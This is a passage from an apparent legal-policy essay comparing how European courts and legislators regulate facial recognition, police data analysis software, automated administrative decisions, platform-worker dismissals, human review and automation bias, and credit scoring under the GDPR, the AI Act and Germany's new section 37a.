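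Bridges won on three of his five grounds (Deka Chambers, *Judgment in Bridges*, 2020). The other two successful grounds were that the force had not carried out a proper data protection impact assessment, which the law already required, and had not met its duty to look into possible bias (Tomlinson, *Use of automatic facial recognition technology unlawful*, 2020). But the judges considered the two deployments proportionate (SCL, *South Wales Police use of facial recognition technology was proportionate*, 2020), so the police could resume deployments once they had better rules.

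The judges held that a police force's own policies can count as "law" for this purpose, without an act of Parliament, if the force publishes them and they limit officers' discretion enough. The judges declined to design those policies and did not decide whether they should be national or local. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), welcomed the judgment as a useful step towards a clear legal framework.

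The government took the least demanding route that the judgment allowed. It amended the national code of practice on surveillance cameras, whose original version Parliament had approved. Under the changes, which took effect in January 2022, police chiefs should publish the categories of people they put on watchlists and their criteria for when and where to use the cameras. They should also ensure that the system instantly deletes data that produce no match. These points follow the judgment almost one for one, so the court's safeguards count as codified, though in a code of practice rather than a statute. The police must take the code into account, but a breach alone is not an offence or a ground for a lawsuit. The College of Policing added national guidance in March 2022.

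Each force still writes its own watchlist policy, and facial recognition has spread well beyond the trial in Wales. In December 2025, more than five years after *Bridges*, the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies, including the possibility of a new regulator. Before the consultation closed in February 2026, the government announced plans to increase the number of facial recognition vans from 10 to 50.

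### Live facial recognition under the AI Act

EU legislators started from the opposite default. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Even then, they may use it only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for.

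| Question | *Bridges* | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may the police look for? | Published policy must limit officers' discretion | Only people within the three exceptions |
| Where and when? | Published policy must give criteria | National law and each authorisation must set limits of place and time |
| Who approves it? | No outside approval required | A judge or independent authority, in advance except in emergencies |
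| What must the police assess? | Data protection and possible bias | Effects on fundamental rights in general |
| Is a statute necessary? | No | Yes, in each member state that wants to allow it |

The last row comes closest to the principle of 1983. If an EU country's parliament passes no law allowing live facial recognition, the police there cannot lawfully use it, whereas a British force can use it under its own published policy. The act also requires outside approval, which *Bridges* did not. In an emergency the police may start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours, and if the judge or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results.

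The Commission published its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021, eight months after *Bridges*. The act and the judgment address the same problems, but the act does not refer to the judgment and the EU had its own reasons to legislate, so they arrived at similar rules independently. Under the act, public bodies must also assess how other high-risk systems affect fundamental rights before first using them, once those rules apply. This duty extends the data protection assessments that judges in The Hague and London had found inadequate. Legislators had already required those assessments, so on this point the courts were enforcing a statute.

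The ban leaves a large gap because it covers only identification in real time or without significant delay. Police who search a database for a face from recorded footage are subject to lighter requirements, although the result may be much the same for the person identified. Neither Bridges nor the judges in his case had reason to consider such searches, because the claim concerned live cameras.

### German police software and the 2023 ruling

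The most detailed ruling came from the court that had decided the census case. In 2017 Hesse bought Gotham, a data platform from the American company Palantir, and named it hessenDATA. It combines police files that officers previously had to search separately, including criminal records, case files, telephone traffic data and the contents of seized phones. Case files also name victims and witnesses. In 2018, after the practice had begun, the state's legislature gave the police a specific power to analyse data in this way, the first in any German state. By late 2022, 2,099 people had access, and the police were using the platform in about 14,000 cases a year. Hamburg copied most of the wording in 2019 but had not yet used its power.

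Both laws allowed analysis to avert a danger and, in "justified individual cases", as a precaution against serious crime. The ruling covers only the precautionary power, which accounted for about 12,000 of Hesse's 14,000 cases, because the complainants had not properly challenged the rest.

In *Automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court built on its earlier rule that authorities may use data only for the purpose for which they collected them, unless a statute permits another. That rule dated from a time when people linked records by hand, which limited what they could find out. The police's analysis software was meant to remove that limit. The court therefore treated automated analysis as a separate intrusion that needs its own justification, even if the police obtained all the data lawfully. How strong the justification must be depends on what the statute lets the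 police do.

| What the statute permits | What it must require |
|---|---|
| Seriously intrusive analysis, such as building profiles of people's movements or relationships | An identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as life or the security of the state |
| Less intrusive analysis | Either an identifiable danger, or the protection of a particularly weighty interest |
| Only what officers could have found more slowly by hand, or only the location of danger spots | Compliance with the limits on the purposes for which the police may use the data |

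An "identifiable danger" requires more than a hunch, but a crime need not be imminent. Specific facts must indicate what kind of incident might happen, that it will happen within a foreseeable time, and who is likely to be involved. General police experience that burglars often strike again would not be enough, but evidence that a known group had chosen its next targets might be.

The laws of Hesse and Hamburg placed almost no limits on data or methods, so they fell into the first row, and "justified individual cases" fell far short of the required threshold. Hesse's interior ministry argued that in practice its police analysed data only when they suspected that someone had committed a listed crime and would commit similar ones. The judges answered that the statute mentioned none of this. The hearing had also revealed that the police assumed further crimes would follow in whole fields of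 criminal activity and treated all the data on the platform as suitable for every case.

On 16 February 2023 the court declared Hamburg's precautionary power void. It let Hesse keep its power until 30 September under interim conditions, partly because the police used it regularly and had not used it to its full extent. Until then, officers had to suspect a particularly serious crime, expect similar crimes that would endanger life or the state, and justify each analysis in writing. They could not use data from measures such as phone tapping or undercover work.

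The ruling also listed ways legislatures could reduce the intrusion and so qualify for a lower threshold. They could exclude social media, biometric data or information from intelligence services. They could require officers to add files by hand for each analysis, restrict the data to suspects and their close contacts, set deletion periods, limit access to a few trained officers, or confine searches to specific terms. To allow analysis before any identifiable danger exists, they would have to rule out self-learning software and write the basic limits into the statute. The judges suggested that Hesse's existing practice could be a starting point for a lawful threshold if the legislature set it out in detail.

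### A drafting guide for the police

German politicians took up the offer quickly. On the day of the ruling, Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, said he would use it to prepare a legal basis for the state's analysis system (Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023)). Bavaria's new power took effect in August 2024. Hesse had rewritten its law in the summer of 2023, before the deadline, with graded thresholds, restrictions on the data available for analysis at an early stage and a ban on self-learning software. Baden-Württemberg passed a similar power in November 2025, months after its police had signed a contract for Palantir's software.

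The rewritten Hessian law adopted several of the court's safeguards and set clearer limits on the police than before. But the ruling also removed much of the legal risk for states that wanted such software and had no law for it, because the judges had held that effective crime prevention was a legitimate aim and that automated analysis could be lawful. Those states only had to draft a suitable law. Within three years, more states had such powers.

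Critics doubt that the legislatures completed even that task. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislatures have made so little use of the options the court explained, especially the choice of which databases to include. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, objects that the police prepare for analysis by merging data on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool before any search. He considers the powers unconstitutional because they set neither time limits nor a threshold for storing data there. The strict conditions in the 2023 ruling mostly concern when officers may run an analysis, so a legislature could follow them closely and leave the pool almost unregulated. The Society for Civil Rights, a German litigation group, challenged Bavaria's law in the Constitutional Court in July 2025.

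The federal government's bills would similarly allow the federal criminal police and the federal police to use automated analysis. *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* (Rohrbach, 2026) argues that they leave questions of discrimination, human control and legal protection unanswered. A further draft would add two sections to the code of criminal procedure, one on biometric searches and one on data analysis. *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall* (Brüning, 2026) criticises the draft for its low thresholds and for not requiring a judge's approval. She also warns that platforms such as Gotham increasingly help determine which patterns look suspicious and which investigations follow.

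The 1983 judges had not pictured a private company writing the software that links the state's data, as happened with hessenDATA. In 2023 the judges mentioned the risk that private or foreign suppliers might gain access to data or manipulate them unnoticed, but they did not have to decide what safeguards this would require. EU law may add some. According to Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, police analysis tools will regularly count as high-risk AI under the AI Act, which would subject them to its rules on documentation, accuracy and human oversight.

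Hesse's licence for the Palantir software is due to end in 2027, according to n-tv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus* (2026). The state's law authorises a type of analysis without naming a supplier, so the police could continue the analysis with another company's product under the same law.

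## When a human must make the decision

The Hessian police platform produces leads, and officers decide what to do with them. Other public systems make the decision themselves, and European judges and legislators have mostly responded by requiring a person to take part. Italian judges borrowed this idea from the GDPR, but a later statute repeats their wording almost exactly. It is unclear how often people who check a computer's output notice its mistakes.

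### The teachers' postings

In 2015 the Italian parliament authorised a national plan to hire teachers on permanent contracts. Candidates ranked the country's provinces by preference, and the education ministry had to work down each ranking. The ministry left the matching to software and did not explain how the software worked.

*Sentenza n. 2270* (2019), a ruling by Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, describes a group of upper-secondary teachers on the hiring lists for Bari who received offers for subjects they had never taught, in lower-secondary schools and distant provinces. Within weeks, colleagues ranked below them got permanent posts in their own home provinces and chosen subjects.

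The teachers sued in January 2016 and lost in the Lazio regional administrative court in Rome. On appeal, the Council of State ordered the ministry in August 2017 to look again for suitable local posts, without deferring to the software. Officials found some, and the judges later treated this as indirect confirmation that the original postings had broken the rules.

The ministry used an algorithm again in 2016 to transfer teachers, and many ended up far from home although there were vacancies in the provinces they had chosen. The teachers' union Gilda asked to see the algorithm and sued when the ministry refused. TAR Lazio's *Diritto di accesso all'algoritmo* covers the lawsuit. In 2017 the Lazio court ordered the ministry to disclose the source code. University experts who examined the code called it confused and incomplete, and found that it mishandled the input data. A Gilda official quoted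 by Molise Tabloid, a regional news site, asked why parts of the code were missing and why its programmers had used two languages for different phases of the transfers.

Claims over individual transfers continued for years. In a judgment reported by La Nuova Procedura Civile (2023), the Bari labour court ruled for a teacher who had complained about her 2016–17 transfer. The court held that the ministry could not make a transfer lawful by handing it to a computer, and had to show that the system had applied proper criteria.

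### From rejection to acceptance

In 2018 the Lazio court held that an algorithm could not make administrative decisions in place of a human. It relied on Law 241 of 1990, the general act on administrative procedure, which lets people take part in decisions that affect them, see the file and receive reasons. A program cannot hear the people affected, and without reasons neither they nor a judge can follow how the authority reached its result. The court added that an authority may not hand a procedure over entirely to an impersonal mechanism, however large or complicated the procedure. It repeated this reasoning on 27 May 2019 in a judgment reproduced in La Nuova Procedura Civile's *No all’utilizzo di algoritmi nei procedimenti amministrativi* (2019), and again that September in judgment no. 10964.

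By then the Council of State had taken the opposite view. In its ruling of 8 April 2019 on the Bari teachers, it encouraged authorities to automate procedures that sort large numbers of applications by objective criteria, because a computer does this faster and careless or dishonest officials cannot interfere. The judges even described such sorting without human intervention as a proper way to meet the constitutional requirement of sound administration.

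The judges attached conditions to the use of algorithms. An algorithm is still an administrative rule written by people, so the authority must make it knowable, including who wrote it, how they developed it, which priorities it applies and what data it uses. The authority must also translate the formula into the legal rule behind it, in terms that citizens and judges can understand. The teachers won their case because nobody could explain their postings. Judges must be able to review the whole process, from the design of the program to the data that staff entered, as thoroughly as they would review an official's decision.

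Italian legislators had offered little guidance. Carloni (2020) notes in *I principi della legalità algoritmica* that Italy's digital administration code did not mention automated decisions and treated computers as aids to human officials. Galetta and D'Ancona write in *Italy*, a chapter on the country's law, that a 1993 government decree provided for automated systems in public decisions, but another decree repealed that rule in 2016.

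The April ruling assumed a rule-based system. The judges mentioned deep learning only in passing, as a reason to constantly test and update an algorithm. An authority can translate a program that matches teachers to provinces into a legal rule, because someone wrote the program from such a rule. The demand for such a translation would be much harder to meet for a learned model.

### The three principles of December 2019

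The next appeal concerned the 2016 transfers. The ministry argued that its algorithm was just its own instructions turned into mathematics. In *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), the Council of State replied that the ministry had assumed its software followed the law and had to prove it, at least by explaining the instructions it had given and how the program worked. The Bari teachers had shown specific breaches of the law, but here the judges held that the method's obscurity was enough to invalidate the procedure.

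The judges therefore upheld the teachers' victory in the Lazio court, but for different reasons. They did not share that court's Orwellian fears, and they thought it wrong to apply every detail of a 1990 procedural law to an automated process. They also saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to decisions that involve no discretion. A software company's wish for confidentiality could not limit disclosure, since a company that supplies tools for exercising public power accepts the transparency that comes with it. The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* had let a similar formula stay secret.

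The judges then drew three principles from the GDPR. People have a right to know that an automated decision concerns them and to receive meaningful information about its logic. The algorithm must not be the only basis for the decision. The authority must prevent the algorithm from discriminating, which may mean correcting its input data.

The judges also strengthened what they borrowed from the GDPR. Article 22 has exceptions, including for decisions authorised by law, but the judges said a human must contribute in every case. Their ban on discrimination came from recital 71, part of the GDPR's preamble, which helps to interpret the regulation but is not binding. By making the ban a principle of Italian administrative law, the judges gave it more force than EU legislators had.

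The December ruling is not entirely consistent. The judges repeated their April view that procedures in which a computer produces the final decision should be encouraged, but they also required that a person be able to overturn the result. The two statements are compatible if an official can check a result when there is reason to, without remaking every decision. This may be the only practical approach when there are many decisions. In Norway, computers settle most individual tax assessments and more than 70% of applications to the state student loan fund, according to studies cited in *Evolving AI-based automation* (Galetta and Hofmann, 2023).

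### From the judgment to the statute

Article 30 of Italy's 2023 Public Contracts Code applies to authorities that use automated tools when they buy goods, services and works. Its clause on human involvement uses the same three verbs as the December judgment, in the same order (*controllare, validare, smentire*). Law 132 of 2025, the country's first general law on AI, covers public administration in Article 14.

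| Principle | Council of State, December 2019 | Public Contracts Code, Article 30 | Law 132/2025, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowable logic | People may know that an automated decision concerns them and receive meaningful information about its logic | Bidders have the same rights, and authorities must publish a list of the tools they use | People concerned must be able to know how the AI works, and its use must be traceable |
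| Human role | A human contribution must be able to check, validate or refute the decision | A human contribution must be able to check, validate or refute the decision | AI may only support the work, and a person remains solely responsible for the decision |
| No discrimination | Authorities should correct inaccurate data and prevent discriminatory effects | Authorities must take technical and organisational measures to do so | No specific duty, though Article 3 of the law includes non-discrimination among its general principles |

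Judges who had ruled on algorithms in 2019 helped draft the 2023 code, which helps explain why it matches the judgment. The government had asked the Council of State to draft the code, as Luigi Carbone recalled in a speech (Carbone 2023, *La scommessa del “Codice dei contratti pubblici” e il suo futuro*). Carbone had presided over the panel that decided the April 2019 case, and he coordinated the drafting commission. Giancarlo Montedoro, who had presided in the December 2019 case, was one of the section presidents leading its working groups. The commission had about three and a half months and delivered its first draft on the deadline of 20 October 2022.

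The three principles therefore count as codified, and the duty to publish a list of tools extends them. But Article 30 is weaker evidence of judicial foresight than Spain's Rider Law. The Spanish government adopted a ruling that others had written, whereas here the judges' own institution prepared the text and the government enacted it by decree. The code also protects companies that bid for contracts, so the teachers whose lawsuits produced the principles gained nothing from it directly. Galetta and D'Ancona note that some scholars argue the code's rules could apply to automated public decisions in general.

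The two authors also treat the human role in Article 14 of Law 132 as codifying the court's principle. The link is looser here, because the wording differs and by 2025 legislators could also draw on the EU's AI Act, which Law 132 cites for its definition of AI. In one respect, Article 14 is closer to the approach the Council of State rejected. The Lazio court had insisted that computers must remain mere instruments of an official's decision, and Article 14 now requires much the same of AI.

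Much depends on when an algorithm counts as only supporting a decision. In a 2025 ruling quoted by Benelli (2025), the Council of State distinguished algorithms that make decisions from those that only assist officials, whose decisions remain strictly human. An authority might now prefer to describe its software as an assistant. Galetta and Hofmann warn that the human decision may be an illusion if the earlier steps are so automated that the official "pushing the final button" cannot check them.

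### Uber and Ola drivers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide what counts as real human involvement. Several drivers had sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, partly because Uber had closed drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber replied that software only flagged suspicious behaviour and that specialist staff made the decisions. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in 2021, relying on Uber's account that two employees had to agree before the company dismissed a driver.

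On 4 April 2023 the appeal court disagreed. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge those employees had, and nobody had talked to the drivers before closing their accounts. The judges considered the human involvement little more than symbolic, so the dismissals were automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. In the Ola case, they applied the same article to automatically generated fraud probability scores and to profiles of drivers' earnings.

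According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the District Court had judged whether a decision's effects were serious enough for Article 22 by considering how sensitive the data were, whether the effects were temporary, how they influenced drivers' behaviour and how much money was at stake. Eight months after the appeal rulings, the EU's Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

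The appeal court was applying a statute, which it interpreted much as Bygrave had proposed in 2000. It added a requirement that the company prove its reviewers were competent. An employer cannot meet that requirement just by adding an approval step.

### The Platform Work Directive

EU legislators went further in Directive 2024/2831 on platform work, adopted in October 2024. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of someone who works through a platform. The platform must give written reasons for the decision and, if the person asks for a review, a substantiated written reply within two weeks. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their automated systems on workers at least every two years. These rules protect self-employed people as well as employees.

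The platform must have enough staff to oversee its systems, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. It may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. The Amsterdam judges examined whether Uber's reviewers knew enough, but the case gave them no reason to consider whether a reviewer might be afraid to disagree with the software.

The European Commission proposed the directive in December 2021, sixteen months before the appeal rulings, and its proposal already included human review of important decisions. The judges and the legislators both built on the GDPR, so they arrived at similar rules.

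Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the EU Platform Work Directive into national law. Spain's Rider Law and Italy's 2022 decree already covered some of the same ground, mainly disclosure, but neither requires a person to decide on a dismissal. If a country misses the deadline, its drivers generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company, so they still depend on the GDPR.

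### Whether reviewers notice errors

A right to a human decision protects people most when the human can tell that the computer is wrong. People tend to rely on an automated system's output even when it is unreliable or other evidence contradicts it, which is known as automation bias. Michigan's experience suggests that this is a real problem, since many of the state's fraud findings were wrong even when staff had been involved.

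Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested for automation bias in 2023 by asking 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%. A hospital would probably not tolerate a system that made errors this often, so the experiment shows how reviewers respond to errors, not how often errors cause harm.

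Public officials did better in a different test. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group all civil servants. Participants were no more inclined to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. In the second experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about an ethnic group, whether it came from a person or an algorithm. The civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers suggested that a recent scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, had made the civil servants more alert.

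Real decisions give some grounds for optimism. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. A technical fault had made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow these scores than the correct ones, even though overriding a score required a supervisor's approval. They could form their own view from the caller's account and the family's records.

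That advantage may explain much of the difference between the studies. A ministry official who compared two Bari teachers' rankings and preferences could have seen at once that something had gone wrong. An official who receives only a fraud score has nothing to compare it with. Galetta and Hofmann add that many officials have no practical means of searching all the underlying databases, and little time to do so. The apparent psychological bias may therefore be a result of how the authority organised the work.

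The timing of the advice also matters. In two experiments by Ujué Agudo and colleagues, published in 2024, participants judged the guilt of fictional defendants with support from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy more when they saw it before making their own judgment than when they saw it afterwards. An authority could therefore ask officials to record a view before they see the score, but it would lose some of the time that automation saves.

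Even good reviewers may not improve on the machine. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination did better when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. But the experiments measured accuracy, and a person facing dismissal may also want someone to hear their side.

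Ben Green examined 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that such rules can do harm. They let authorities adopt flawed tools by pointing to a human safeguard, and they shift blame to front-line staff. He argued that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. No court in the Italian or Dutch cases asked for such evidence.

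### Human oversight in the AI Act

The AI Act is the first major statute to name automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware that they may be prone to automation bias.

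The rule addresses a problem that the courts had mostly missed. The Council of State required a person with the power to refute the result, but did not consider what that person would need to know. The Amsterdam appeal court came closest to addressing the problem. French and EU legislators had worried much earlier that people would defer to computers, but had responded by restricting automated decisions rather than regulating how the reviewer works.

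A system can be designed for human oversight and still be used without it. The Future of Privacy Forum made this point about the Commission's draft AI Act, under which providers only had to make oversight possible, so an organisation could buy such a system and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR. Based on earlier cases, including a Portuguese regulator's decision on software that monitored students during exams, the Forum concluded that reviewers need clear instructions or training on when to follow a recommendation. The final act partly addresses this problem by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

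Italy's Law 241 of 1990 makes a named official responsible for each administrative procedure. *Considerazioni sul procedimento di reclutamento algoritmico*, an article on automated recruitment, argues that human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act should be based on that official's duties. The Council of State had remarked in December 2019 that this official plainly could not be a machine.

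The act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. In Cardiff, one officer compared the two pictures. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, so the rule may not apply where an error could lead to an arrest.

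Article 14 relies heavily on awareness. The results from the Dutch civil servants suggest that awareness can help, but the judge in *Loomis* cited risk scores despite a written warning about their purpose. The act does not require reviewers to record their own view first, and Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how often reviewers catch errors.

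## Credit scores and the duty to explain them

A person can contest a computer's output only if they know what went into it. Germany has had a twelve-year dispute over whether people may know what goes into their credit scores. The credit bureau SCHUFA collects data from banks, phone companies and shops, and sells them scores that estimate how likely a customer is to pay. German judges at first let SCHUFA keep the calculation secret. EU judges then limited that secrecy, and since 20 November 2026 a German statute has required bureaus to disclose the most important weights.

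### The 2014 ruling on the secret formula

A scoring program typically gives each characteristic a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. A common method, logistic regression, uses the formula p = 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is the total. Suppose everyone starts with 3 points, an unpaid debt subtracts 1.5 and a home loan adds 0.5. A customer with both has a total of 2 and an estimated 88% chance of paying. Without the debt, the total would be 3.5 and the chance 97%. A lender that requires at least 90% would refuse this customer because of the debt.

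In the 2014 case, a woman failed to get car finance after SCHUFA reported on her. SCHUFA sent her the data it held, but she also wanted to know how it had calculated her scores. On 28 January 2014 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled that she could learn which of her data had gone into the scores and little more. The judges let SCHUFA withhold the formula, the general values in it, the weight of each element and the way it formed comparison groups (Blasek, 2025). The customer in the example would learn that the bureau had counted the debt and the home loan, but would not learn the figures 3, 1.5 or 0.5.

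The judges were following Parliament. In its 2009 rules on scoring, Parliament wanted people to understand their scores but also wanted bureaus to keep their formulas as trade secrets. The judges also thought that the lender made the decision and the bureau merely helped to prepare it, so the rules on automated decisions applied only if a lender acted on the score alone, without examining the case further.

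### The score as a decision

That view left a gap, which became clear when a lender refused a loan to an applicant whom the court papers call OQ. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but would not disclose the weights. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to act against the company, and OQ sued the state. The administrative court in Wiesbaden recognised that a bank that refuses a loan cannot explain the score, because it does not know how the bureau calculated it. The bureau does know but, if it makes no decision, has no duty to explain one. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a comment on the digital rights site netzpolitik.org, likens the applicant's position to a game of ping-pong between the bank and the bureau.

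On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-634/21 that a bureau that automatically generates a credit score can be making an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. This applies if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract. The judges interpreted "decision" broadly, partly because a narrow reading would have let companies avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between two firms. They also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. Under the ruling, a bureau needs one of the article's exceptions to generate such scores, and it must give the applicant meaningful information about the logic involved.

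The German federation of consumer organisations, vzbv (2026), believes the ruling clearly strengthened consumers' rights. According to Bergmann's *SCHUFA-Score* (2026), it changed little in practice at first because section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act already contained an exception for scoring. The EU judges seriously doubted that section 31 was compatible with the GDPR, but they left that question to the court in Wiesbaden.

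### What counts as an explanation

The EU judges had not yet said what "meaningful information" meant. In the next case, from Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian courts found that the bureau owed her an explanation, but the parties then disagreed over what would satisfy that duty.

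On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that the bureau must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not understand either. The judges suggested that a bureau could explain how much different personal data would have changed the result. In the earlier example, the customer would learn that the estimate would have been 97% without the debt. This would be more useful to most people than the formula and would reveal less about the bureau's method.

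The court also ruled that a bureau claiming trade secrets must hand the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests in each case. National law may not let trade secrets prevail as a rule. (An Idaho judge had taken a similar approach in 2016, when he suggested a protective order for a copyrighted assessment booklet.) The blanket protection that SCHUFA won in 2014 therefore no longer holds where Article 22 applies, although the formula itself may remain secret.

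The judges were interpreting a phrase that legislators had adopted in 2016 and that had applied since 2018. A similar phrase was already in the 1995 directive, so legislators had promised an explanation long before any court specified what it should contain.

### Section 37a of the German act

The German government drafted its response within four months of the 2023 ruling. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Ersten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes* (2024) proposed replacing section 31 with a new section 37a, citing C-634/21 as one reason. Parliament did not finish the bill before the 2025 election. The next coalition attached a revised section 37a to a consumer credit bill, which the Bundestag passed on 17 April 2026. The Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026) contains the final text of section 37a, whose five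 subsections relate to the three earlier rulings as follows.

| Subsection | 2014, secret formula | 2023, score as decision | 2025, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Permits scoring | Overridden on whether a bureau decides | Codified | No bearing |
| 2. Bans certain inputs | No bearing | Extended | No bearing |
| 3. Limits which debts count | No bearing | No bearing | No bearing |
| 4. Requires an explanation | Overridden on weights | Extended | Converged |
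| 5. Gives a right to a human decision | No bearing | Codified | No bearing |

Subsection 1 creates an exception to Article 22 for scores that predict a person's behaviour so that a company can decide on a contract with them, and for scores that credit bureaus calculate from information about debts. It covers companies that create scores as well as those that use them, which follows the EU court's view that the bureau may be the one deciding. The Bundestag's legal affairs committee stated in its *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) that the section adapts the level of protection to new EU case law. The legislators therefore accepted the court's classification and used the power Article 22 gives member states to make exceptions. SCHUFA's scoring remains lawful, but under stricter conditions.

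**Subsection 2** sets most of these conditions. A score may not draw on:

- sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin
- age, sex or name
- data from the use of social networks
- payments into and out of bank accounts
- addresses

Nobody may score a minor, and the data must be demonstrably relevant under a scientifically recognised statistical method. These rules extend the EU court's ruling, which called for safeguards, including sound statistical methods and protection against discrimination, but did not list any inputs.

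The ban on addresses reverses legislators' own earlier choice. Under the old section 31, a bureau could use addresses as long as the score was not based exclusively on them. The committee concluded that this rule did not adequately account for the risk of discrimination, and that the word "exclusively" made it easy to evade. A bureau could presumably have complied by adding one minor input to a score based mostly on where people lived. The 2024 bill already banned addresses, and the 2026 version added the bans on age and sex.

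As with Illinois's ban on postcodes, other inputs may carry the same information as the banned ones. According to Bergmann, SCHUFA's newest score uses the age of a customer's oldest bank contract. A 22-year-old cannot have a 20-year-old current account, so this criterion must carry some information about age, even though the bureau never uses a date of birth. The statute does not mention such substitutes, so judges will have to decide whether the ban covers them.

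Subsection 3 comes from older German law. When a bureau scores someone's ability to pay, it may count an unpaid debt only if there is good evidence that the person owes it. A final court judgment or the debtor's express acknowledgement is enough, for example. Otherwise the creditor must normally have sent at least two written reminders, the first at least four weeks earlier, and warned the debtor that a bureau might take the debt into account. Reminders alone are not enough if the person disputes the debt.

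Under subsection 4, which deals with secrecy, anyone who creates such a score must, on request, tell the person in clear and simple language which data and criteria were used, how the most influential criteria were weighted, how informative the particular score is to a lender, and which scores the company has produced and who received them. The company must keep the necessary information for a year. This overrides the 2014 ruling on weights. The customer in the example would learn that an unpaid debt counts three times as much as a home loan, but not necessarily the starting value or the formula.

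The four items appeared in the same words in the 2024 bill, eleven months before the EU court explained what it expected. The legislators and judges arrived at similar rules independently but chose different forms of explanation. The court suggested telling a person how different data would have changed their result, whereas a list of weights describes how the model treats people in general. A bureau that supplies only the weights might therefore fall short of the 2025 ruling.

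The committee suggested conveying what a score can tell a lender by stating the Gini coefficient, which here measures how well a score separates people who pay from people who do not, from 0 for pure chance to 1 for perfect separation. Few applicants will know what a Gini coefficient means, but the committee also recommended comparing the score with those of other groups in the population.

The section as passed omits a safeguard from the 2024 bill. The bill would have added a general exception for trade secrets to people's right of access to their data, but barred companies from using that exception for scores. The section does not mention trade secrets, so when a bureau invokes one, the German courts will have to apply the case-by-case balancing that the EU judges prescribed.

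Under subsection 5, a person may contest a decision based on a score, give their own view and have a human decide. The legislators took these rights from Article 22, and the EU judges had already held that a national exception must include them. The committee specified that the rights cover only decisions the company makes itself. A bank employee can therefore reconsider a refusal but cannot recalculate the score. A SCHUFA employee can correct the score but cannot order the bank to lend, so some applicants may still be sent back and forth between the two.

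The committee expected these reviews to take little work. It assumed that people would ask bureaus for 8 million disclosures a year, that 5% would contain something negative, and that 5% of those would lead to a challenge, or 20,000 challenges a year. It allowed 15 minutes for each, including finding the data and writing a reply. The experiments on human review suggest that a reviewer needs independent information to catch an error, and 15 minutes leaves little time to gather any.

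Consumer associations may make up for some of this. The act also adds section 37a to the consumer protection laws that qualified associations can enforce in court, so they can seek an order against an unlawful scoring practice without waiting for a refused customer to sue.

The Greens voted against the credit bill as a whole but called its new scoring rules important and overdue. The right-wing AfD argued that the rules would have little effect. Article 22 of the GDPR has a separate exception for explicit consent, so the party predicted that applicants would consent to the use of banned data in return for better terms. The objection is plausible, since section 37a leaves the GDPR's exceptions in place. But consent under the GDPR must be freely given, and a bank that made every loan conditional on it would run a considerable legal risk.

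### The German judgments of October 2026

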